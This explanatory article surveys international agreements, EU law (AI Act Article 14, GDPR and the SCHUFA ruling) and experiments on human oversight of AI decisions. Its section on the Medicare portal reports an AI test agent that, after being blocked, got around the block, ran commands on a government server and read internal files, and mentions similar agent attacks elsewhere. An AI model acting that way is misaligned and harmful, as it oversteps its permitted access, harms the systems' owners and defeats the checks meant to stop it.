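# International agreements on human oversight of AI decisions

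## What it means to keep humans in charge, and why states seek agreements

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop what an AI system does. Governments have begun to include it in international agreements. A few of these are binding treaties, but many more are declarations with no legal force. They cover subjects from data protection to nuclear weapons.

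The demand behind these agreements comes from political and religious leaders, who express it in similar words. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned repeatedly that AI "must always be under human control", as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026). At the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 23 November 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI with effective human oversight among its principles. He added that "the ultimate responsibility for decision-making must always remain with human beings", according to the text on his official website, PMIndia. Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine) on the subject on 15 May 2026, as the Holy See Press Office announced in *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In a passage quoted in Lopez's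 *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence*, Leo calls for human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", to determine the use and limits of new technology.

Some governments doubt that human oversight of AI requires international institutions. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, the US representative rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. A government that rejects international control can still want its own officials to check what AI systems do.

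### Three meanings of human control

The statements sound alike partly because "human control" is vague. It can mean at least three things, and an agreement that secures one may do nothing for the others.

Keeping humans in charge can mean that a person decides each case. A machine may supply information, but no action follows until a person has decided. Guterres asked for this when he told the Security Council that any decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with humans — not machines".

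It can also mean that a person watches a system in use, which may act thousands of times a day, and has the power to step in. Modi's phrase "effective human oversight" fits this reading most naturally, though he did not define it.

Keeping humans in charge can also mean that a society decides which AI systems are built and deployed. In July 2026 Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum in Geneva, by complaining that an experiment was running on whole societies "without a plan and without consent", according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. Having officials approve a system's outputs would not resolve that complaint, because it concerns whether people ever agreed to the system.

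Two governments could truthfully say that humans remain in charge while running very different systems. In one country, society might choose, through a long and open debate and a vote in parliament, to let software pay out fuel subsidies with nobody reviewing individual cases. In another, an official might sign every decision, but the ministry runs software bought from abroad that no legislature discussed and that the official cannot refuse.

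Modi's sentence about responsibility adds a further complication, because a minister can be legally and politically responsible for a system even if no official ever looks at what it does. Responsibility determines who answers for a mistake but not whether anyone was in a position to prevent it, and the wording of an agreement has to deal with both.

### One benefits claim, with the person in different places

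Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 disability benefit claims a day and uses software to score them. One claim comes from a warehouse worker with a back injury, and the software scores it as a refusal.

With a *human in the loop*, a caseworker must approve the refusal before it takes effect. If the caseworker spends ten minutes on each file, a day's 1,000 claims take about 167 hours of work, or some 21 full-time staff. The office will be under constant pressure to shorten the ten minutes. A caseworker with thirty seconds per file can still click "approve" 1,000 times, and the procedure will look the same on paper. People also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

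With a *human on the loop*, the software refuses the claim by itself while a supervisor watches and can intervene. This needs far fewer people and suits faults that show up as patterns, but it does little about a single wrong decision. A supervisor might notice that refusals in one district have doubled since Monday and halt the system there. The same supervisor will almost certainly miss the warehouse worker, whose refusal looks like any other on a screen of totals.

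In *human review*, an official re-examines the claim after the refusal has taken effect and the worker has objected. Guterres described roughly this when he told India's AI summit in 2026 that people must be able to understand decisions, challenge them and get answers, as quoted in Open Magazine's *Guterres Urges Science-Led Global Cooperation, Calls for Facts Over Hype*. Review is efficient because the office re-examines only the decisions people complain about. But the worker has to know that software made the decision, know that an appeal exists, and get by without the money in the meantime. Those who don't appeal get no review, and they may well be the people least able to appeal.

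A careful office would probably combine all of these. In each arrangement, the official needs the evidence in the file, enough time to read it, and the authority to overturn the result without having to justify every departure from the score. Where those are missing, the official's presence can do harm because it makes the decision look considered. Leo describes a similar case in his encyclical. As Deseret News (2026) reports it, when algorithms decide who gets opportunities or resources, no human is actually accountable, and an appearance of neutrality makes the injustice hard to challenge.

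Society decides whether the office should score disabled people with software at all, as part of choosing which systems to use. The caseworker, the supervisor and the reviewer have no say in that decision.

### Norms, soft law and treaties

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. It need not be written down or legally binding. A government that breaks a norm may damage its reputation or draw complaints, but nobody can take it to court for that alone.

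Soft law consists of written norms, such as principles, declarations and recommendations, that states endorse without legal obligation. Many such texts address AI. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by writers from the Partnership on AI, lists the ethics recommendation of UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture), the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large industrial democracies. Governments can agree on such texts quickly, partly because breaking them has few consequences.

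A treaty creates legal duties between states in stages, which news reports often run together. Suppose 90 states negotiate a treaty that lets anyone refused a benefit by software have an official review the decision. Sixty states *sign*. Signing signals support, and a signatory should avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it ratifies or backs out, but it does not yet owe anyone a review. Twenty-five of the signatories then *ratify*, formally consenting to be legally bound, which usually requires approval at home, often from a parliament. If the text sets a minimum of twenty ratifications, the treaty *enters into force* once the twentieth arrives. It then binds the 25 states that ratified. The other 35 signatories still don't have to provide reviews, and the 30 states that negotiated but did not sign have no duties under the treaty. The headline "Sixty countries sign AI treaty" would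 be accurate, but readers could wrongly conclude that all 60 are bound.

How negotiators make decisions matters as much as the legal form. Under a *consensus rule*, any participating state can block a decision by objecting, while under voting, a majority can adopt a text over objections. Consensus keeps powerful states in the negotiations, but because each can veto any clause, the text tends toward what the most reluctant participant will accept. Voting can produce a stronger text, but it cannot force the outvoted states to ratify it, and they may be the ones whose conduct prompted the talks.

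Treaties also reach companies only indirectly. International law does not bind companies, and their human rights commitments remain voluntary, according to a Partnership on AI paper. A treaty on automated refusals would therefore affect the firm that sells the scoring software only once each state had passed its own law.

The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization treaty, suggests why states might want a treaty. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a treaty brings a governing body and a permanent secretariat, and the ratification process gives its rules a legitimacy that helps governments carry them out. Uruguay relied on the convention when it defended a tobacco measure before a legal tribunal. States can add protocols later, but these also take time. The convention's protocol on illicit trade dates from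 2012 and entered into force in 2018. According to the same paper, treaty negotiations can also fail or produce an unworkable text, and they cost a great deal long before they yield anything.

### Why a state might drop oversight

Human review is slow, and faster decisions are sometimes an advantage. In a hypothetical example, two states compete for the business of companies that sell automated loan decisions, and both require a person to review refusals. If one state drops the requirement, companies there decide faster and more cheaply, and business moves there from the other state. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the payoff to state A and then to state B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

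| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. So A does better by dropping review whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, although they would prefer the 3 each had at the start. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if both governments care about borrowers and sincerely prefer a world where everyone keeps review.

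An agreement can change the sums. Let *q* be the probability that others detect a state that drops review, and *F* the penalty it then suffers. A state that drops review while the other keeps it now expects 4 − *qF*. Restraint holds if that is no better than the 3 it gets by keeping review:

4 − *qF* ≤ 3, so *qF* ≥ 1.

The same threshold applies when the other state has dropped review, because the gain from following it is also 1 (2 instead of 1). If detection is certain, a penalty of 1 is enough. The penalty has to be 2 if the chance of detection is one in two, and 10 if it is one in ten, which is more than double the best payoff in the table. If *q* or *F* is zero, raising the other makes no difference.

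Whether leaders keep an agreement depends on the consequences they expect from breaking it. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes enforcement as a strategy of deterrence that sets expectations about what will follow a breach, with punishment as only one part. These expectations matter because the world has no police force to impose the penalty *F*. For enforcement, the Partnership on AI lists international courts, countermeasures such as sanctions by the injured state, and decisions of the UN Security Council, which geopolitical divisions often paralyse.

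Sometimes the other state can impose the penalty. Suppose that the two states play this game every year, that each values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, and that either will permanently drop review once it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats for one year gains 1 immediately. If caught, it loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3), a loss worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today. With certain detection, cheating brings no net gain once *d* reaches one half. If the chance of detection is only one in four, *d* has to reach 0.8. Patient governments can therefore hold each other to an agreement without a court, provided that each can see what the other is doing.

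Oversight is hard to observe from abroad. A state can keep its review requirement in law while its reviewers approve everything in seconds. Proposals to verify compliance are meant to raise *q*, but that looks difficult when compliance depends on how much attention an official gives a file.

The game does not describe every case, though, and it is easy to overuse. If the welfare office's software wrongly refuses the warehouse worker's claim, the worker suffers hardship and the state faces appeals and angry voters. A neighbouring country that automates all its refusals does no harm to a state that keeps its reviewers. If that state's payoff is 3 for keeping review and 2 for dropping it, whatever the neighbour does, it will keep review without a treaty or penalty. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a problem as "benign" when states' preferences are identical and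 more "malign" the further they diverge. Some scholars call ozone protection benign for the European Community, whose members met their targets quickly. Others call chloride in shared rivers malign, because upstream and downstream states want different things.

States may have reasons to seek agreements even where the problem is benign. Guterres told the India summit that a patchwork of rules would raise costs and weaken safety, and that common ways of testing systems would make countries' rules compatible. This is a coordination problem, closer to agreeing on plug sockets than to disarmament, and it needs little enforcement because nobody gains by deviating. Harm across borders is a stronger reason to agree. The Partnership on AI paper warns about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks through software tools with little human direction. Many of them work online, so lax supervision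 in one country can lead to a security breach in another.

### Whether treaties work at all

All of this assumes that treaties can change what governments do, and the broadest evidence is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the quantitative research on treaties among more than two countries. The team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, as lead author Steven Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of them reported results in enough detail for a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

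Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, was associated with less. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

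The team then asked whether treaty design makes a difference. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. Poirier defines these as provisions for a specific sanction or consequence, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body, from a court, committee or other legal authority. Complaint procedures, transparency mechanisms and oversight mechanisms showed no such link. ("Oversight" here means checking whether states comply, not officials watching software.) This is roughly what the two-state game predicts, because reporting and monitoring raise *q*, which achieves nothing while *F* is zero.

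Trade treaties, however, worked with or without formal enforcement. This is consistent with the game, because a country that cheats on tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, even if the treaty specifies no penalty. A government that lets software refuse its own citizens' claims faces no comparable penalty, because other countries will not retaliate by mistreating their own claimants.

The venue also seems to matter. Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD had measurable effects, but those from UN agencies and human rights organisations did not. Effects also tended to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grew, which Poirier and Hoffman think may be because countries water down texts to reach consensus. This is bad news for anyone who wants a universal agreement on AI. So is the finding on enforcement, because governments would have to accept penalties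 that might one day be used against them.

The oddest result is that the size of the effect depended on when studies started measuring. Hoffman reports the largest effects in studies that started from a treaty's signing, much smaller ones in studies that started from ratification, and none in those that started from entry into force. His team interprets this to mean that negotiation itself changes behaviour, through publicity and contact between officials, more than the later legal duty does. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if governments mostly signed treaties about things they had already begun to do.

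This second possibility is an old problem in the field. States choose which treaties to join, so a difference between members and non-members may reflect the kind of state that joins. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that this selection bias exists but deny that it explains the whole difference. After matching, which compares states that looked alike beforehand, they still found substantial and statistically significant effects of treaty commitments. They argue in the abstract that a treaty can both attract certain kinds of states and constrain them. Selection can also hide a treaty's benefits. Almost every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, leaving few non-members for comparison, so the child labour figure deserves a good deal of caution.

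The same doubt applies to the enforcement result. States don't add penalty clauses to treaties at random. They may accept them mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case the clause would reflect commitment more than create it. The team planned the comparison before seeing the results, and its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists analyses by policy area, enforcement mechanism and the number of countries involved. Planning ahead guards against fishing for patterns, but the evidence is still correlational.

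To compare outcomes as different as health and trade, the team converted each estimate into a Z-statistic, which divides the estimate by its margin of uncertainty. This puts everything on one scale but loses the size of the effect, since a tiny change in a huge dataset can score higher than a large change in a small one. The pooled results also cover only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties have either not worked or lack rigorous study, but a lack of study doesn't show that a treaty failed.

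The review appeared in August 2022, before states had concluded any treaty devoted to AI, so it applies to AI oversight only by analogy. But most agreements on oversight would fall under human rights or security, where the team found no measurable benefit, so the burden of proof is on their supporters. Hoffman goes further and thinks treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they contain enforcement mechanisms.

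## The European Union's human oversight rules and the limits of national law

The European Union (EU) has enforcement powers that most treaties lack. Its regulations bind companies directly in all 27 member states, regulators can fine companies that disobey, and one court decides what the regulations mean. The EU should therefore be better able than other international arrangements to secure human oversight by law. Its main rules on human oversight are in two regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 gives people rights over automated decisions about them. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for how companies build and run risky AI systems.

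### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Its main duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* with amendments up to July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must receive it in a form that makes this oversight possible.

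Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. In the earlier welfare office example, an overseer would need to know, say, that the software's training data included very few back injuries. The overseer would also need a screen that made a sudden doubling of refusals easy to see.

Article 14 requires providers to make it possible for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the only duty that concerns the overseer's own mind, and it is weak because the article does not require anyone to measure how often overseers defer to the machine. Experiments are needed to find out whether a warning changes their behaviour.

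They must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 might mean that a claim has a 70% chance of being invalid or that it looks worse than 70% of other claims. A caseworker who confuses the two could refuse valid claims.

Finally, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. An override helps the warehouse worker whose claim the software wrongly refused, and stopping the system protects people whose claims it would have handled later.

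These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so a provider could probably comply with a system that refuses claims by itself, as long as a supervisor can watch, override and stop it. The article also sets no minimum time per file or maximum number of files per person, so a caseworker with thirty seconds for each claim may have all the listed powers but no chance to use them.

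Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a watchlist, is subject to a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation can greatly reduce errors. If each checker lets through one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, the pair lets through one in a hundred, but the rate stays at one in ten if the second checker sees the first one's answer and simply agrees.

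However, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained or imprisoned.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, and employers must inform workers before using one in the workplace. Police who use biometric identification on recorded footage may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the output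 alone.

A regulator could read "necessary support" to include enough time to read a file. But the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and a welfare office would surely cite that in reply. The logging provision may be more useful because it could supply evidence that is otherwise hard to get. If the logs record when each approval happened, an inspector can see, for example, that a caseworker approved 900 refusals in a morning.

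### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. Even when a company relies on contract or consent, the person is entitled to human review, which includes at least the right to demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

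The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because a company can put an employee at the end of the process and argue that a human decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint, and she appealed. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked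 the CJEU whether producing a score could itself count as an automated decision.

Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. To assess its effects, the judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays such a determining role.

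The judges also worried about a gap in the law that could leave OQ without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe her the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA works out its scores.

Suppose 100 people with the same low score apply to each of two banks. At Bank A, a loan officer sees the score, signs the form and refuses 97 of them. At Bank B, officers also check payslips, rent records and existing debts, and refuse 55. The score is very likely the decision at Bank A, even though an officer signs the form, but probably not at Bank B. The judgment sets no percentage of refusals above which the score counts as the decision, so there would be real doubt about a bank that refused 80.

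Refusal rates can also mislead, because Bank A's 97 applicants may all have had incomes too low for the loan, and the officer would have refused them without seeing a score. To find out whether the score determines the outcome, someone would have to compare the officer's decisions with and without it. The CJEU did not have to do this, because it accepted the German court's finding. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholarship, points out that the result depends on that factual finding. The same score could therefore count as a decision when the agency sells it to one lender but only as information when it sells it to another, and the agency may not know which applies.

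When a score counts as a decision, the GDPR prohibits it unless an exception applies, even if the person affected has not invoked the prohibition. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

The SCHUFA judgment is useful for oversight because its test depends on what happens to applicants rather than on the employee's role. If a contractor scored disability claims and the welfare office followed the scores almost every time, the same reasoning would suggest that the contractor had decided the claims. In effect, the test depends on whether anyone overrides the software in practice, while Article 14 concerns whether an overseer could.

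### The delay of 2026

Europeans can already use their GDPR rights, but the AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply. The high-risk rules for credit, employment and similar uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force a week earlier and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay is not a general pause on European AI regulation, according to the National Law Review.

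The legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and testing arrangements. A company ordered to make its software "effectively" overseeable can fairly ask what that involves. Even with its own regulators and courts, the EU could not keep to its own timetable for human oversight.

A transitional rule may matter more than the dates. If a high-risk system is already in use when the duties begin, they will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs credit software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could stay outside Article 14 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the rules would eventually cover the welfare office.

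The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, while the amended version requires them only to take measures to "support the development" of that understanding. The duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems is separate, but wider understanding of AI among staff would have made those overseers easier to find.

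### How far European law reaches

The AI Act applies beyond the EU's borders. According to *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision from before the Omnibus, the Act binds any provider that sells a system in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act also binds providers and deployers abroad if the system's output is used in the EU. A French insurer therefore cannot avoid the rules by sending its files to a company outside the EU to be scored by software there.

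European rules may also spread because others adopt them voluntarily, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Companies may prefer to build one product to the strictest standard, and legislatures may copy the text. Brazil's data protection law of 2018 followed the GDPR closely and gave people a right to have a natural person review automated decisions. In 2019 Brazil removed the words "by a natural person", so people still have a right to a review, but another machine can carry it out. Brazil's law is therefore evidence for the Brussels effect in general, but some evidence against it for human oversight.

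There is little evidence of the AI Act's influence outside the EU, since companies have not yet had to obey its high-risk rules in the EU. Some of its requirements are likely to spread more than others. A provider that builds a stop button for European customers will probably leave it in the version it sells elsewhere, because removing it costs money. But the trained overseer with the authority to use the button works for the deployer, and a deployer in a country without such a rule saves a salary by not employing one.

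Even inside the EU, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including when a private company runs them. It covers products sold for both military and civilian use, but not an army's military use of a civilian product. A contributor to Verfassungsblog argues that this exception risks adding legal uncertainty to an already uncertain area. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the grounds that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

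The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Legislators must have seen this as a modest concession to laboratories when they drafted it.

### The American alternative

In the United States, by contrast, President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies, including OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At the ceremony, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

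The Accord describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses both, and a board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The companies also commit to preventing their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

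On paper, this covers models still in training, which the AI Act leaves out. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or single testing method. In terms of the two-state game, an auditor might raise the chance of detection, *q*, but the legal penalty, *F*, is zero. A company that breaks its word risks embarrassment, and perhaps stricter rules later. On 4 October, Trump also announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

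State laws fill part of the gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. However, the law defines these incidents narrowly, mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. A state can regulate companies that do business there, but it cannot commit the United States to warn another country.

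### The agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia showed the limits of each system. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased AI agent that it had asked to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked it, but it found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

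The damage was small. The agent had found that it could run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The timetable is more troubling. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. Some reports put the breach on 18 June.

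| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
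| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out only while searching through billions of past training and test runs, a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It then waited 29 days before emailing Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He apologised and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explained that OpenAI had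 contacted technical staff rather than ministers because its people saw the breach as a technical matter.

Several countries' laws could have applied to this. Australia has the clearest claim, because the server belonged to its government. Its Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data, but the main offence requires that a person intend the access and know it is unauthorised. Kwon told the inquiry that the breaches were accidental, and nobody has shown that any employee intended them. In October the government was still considering whether the agent's actions had broken Australian law.

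Australia was also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents. If it had already required companies to report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to notify the Australian government by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The law would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because the 72 hours would have started only when the company knew of the incident. To shorten that period, Australia would have had to require OpenAI to watch its agents during tests, which means regulating work inside an American laboratory.

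The United States could have done that directly, but the Accord came three months after the breach and creates no legal duty. Its four layers, as Crowell & Moring and Business Standard describe them, do not include telling the victim. California's reporting law probably would not have helped either. The agent injured nobody and took aggregate statistics, and any report would have gone to a state office in California.

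European law would probably not have done much better if the portal had been in Lisbon. The European Commission explains that the AI Act does not cover research and development before release, and this agent was unreleased. A regulator might argue that running the agent on the live internet counted as testing in real-world conditions, which would bring it back within the Act. Even then, Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent looking up health spending is not obviously one. The GDPR would have had little relevance without personal data.

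Australia could also appeal to international law. Just Security explains that states arguably have a duty to take care that AI agents developed on their territory do not harm other countries. But a private company's agent does not act for the state, and a state is usually responsible only for harm that its government could have foreseen. In June the United States could say that it had no warning, but that excuse is weaker after the events of that summer.

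### Whether national law is enough

The strongest evidence for national law is its power over companies. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to the AI systems it supervises, impose fines, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. No AI treaty has a body with such powers, and the research on treaties suggests penalties matter most. A government can also act without waiting for its rivals. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting there and in other countries.

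Pressure from one country may have been enough to change OpenAI's habits. The company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alert if they misuse the internet. When another agent hacked a New South Wales government system, OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours. These changes required no treaty, though it is hard to separate Australia's influence from the general alarm over Hugging Face.

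Supporters of international agreements can answer that Australia was well placed to press OpenAI. It is a rich country where OpenAI wants to do business, and its parliament could get a senior executive to fly in and apologise. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. An agent looking for answers goes wherever the data is, including countries that have no AI regulator and whose markets are too small for a threat of exclusion to matter.

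Even Australia has reasons to hesitate over imposing strict oversight, because it wants American AI companies to invest there and the US government has already criticised its rules for technology companies. Such a government may accept weaker oversight than it would choose if other countries were imposing the same rules.

Evidence is the harder problem, because Australia's systems did not detect the breach and the records that revealed it belonged to a company in another country. A regulator can punish a company under national law for hiding an incident only if the regulator learns of the incident. An agreement under which states made their own AI companies keep such records, monitor agents in testing and warn foreign victims would address this. It would have helped Australia in June only if the United States had joined and passed a law to carry it out.

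## What experiments show about human overseers

Experiments have found that human overseers often approve an AI system's mistakes and often overturn decisions it got right. Supporters of human oversight assume that it will improve a system's decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act gives overseers the power to override a system, but that power helps only if they use it on the right cases.

### Automation bias and reasonable trust

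Green (2022) explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert. For example, a welfare caseworker might overlook a missing medical report because the software did not flag the file. In an error of commission, a person acts on the system's wrong advice. The caseworker might read a report saying that a warehouse worker cannot lift anything, but still refuse the claim because the software's score points to refusal.

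The bias comes from mostly sensible habits. Someone who has found the software right in fifty files in a row will probably read the next one less closely. Following the software also feels safer than contradicting it. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, because responsibility seems to pass to the source of the advice.

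Deferring to software is often right. Suppose the software is right about 98% of claims, a caseworker working alone is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 claims, only the caseworker will be right on about 18, and only the software on about 98. When they disagree, the software is right roughly 84% of the time, so a caseworker who knows nothing else about the claim should defer.

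A caseworker shows automation bias when they have relevant information that the software lacked or misread but defer to it anyway. If the file shows that the software scored the wrong person's medical records, being right 98% of the time is no reason to accept that score. But because the software is usually right, telling overseers to be more sceptical in general could make results worse. They need to know where the software tends to fail and to have evidence that it lacked or misread.

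### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran one of the larger experiments on professional overseers. Gaudeul and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a stand-in for a loan, 100 units of play money that grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

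The team then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version ignored both. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no software, a third saw the fair version's recommendations, and a third saw the generic version's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

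Even when the software gave one applicant its strongest recommendation, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Choosing at random would have produced 50%. The table compares the average results of their choices with what they would have achieved by always following the software.

| | Lending: units repaid per 100 lent | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without software | 109.1 | 59.1 |
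| Professionals with generic software | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic software's recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with fair software | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair software's recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

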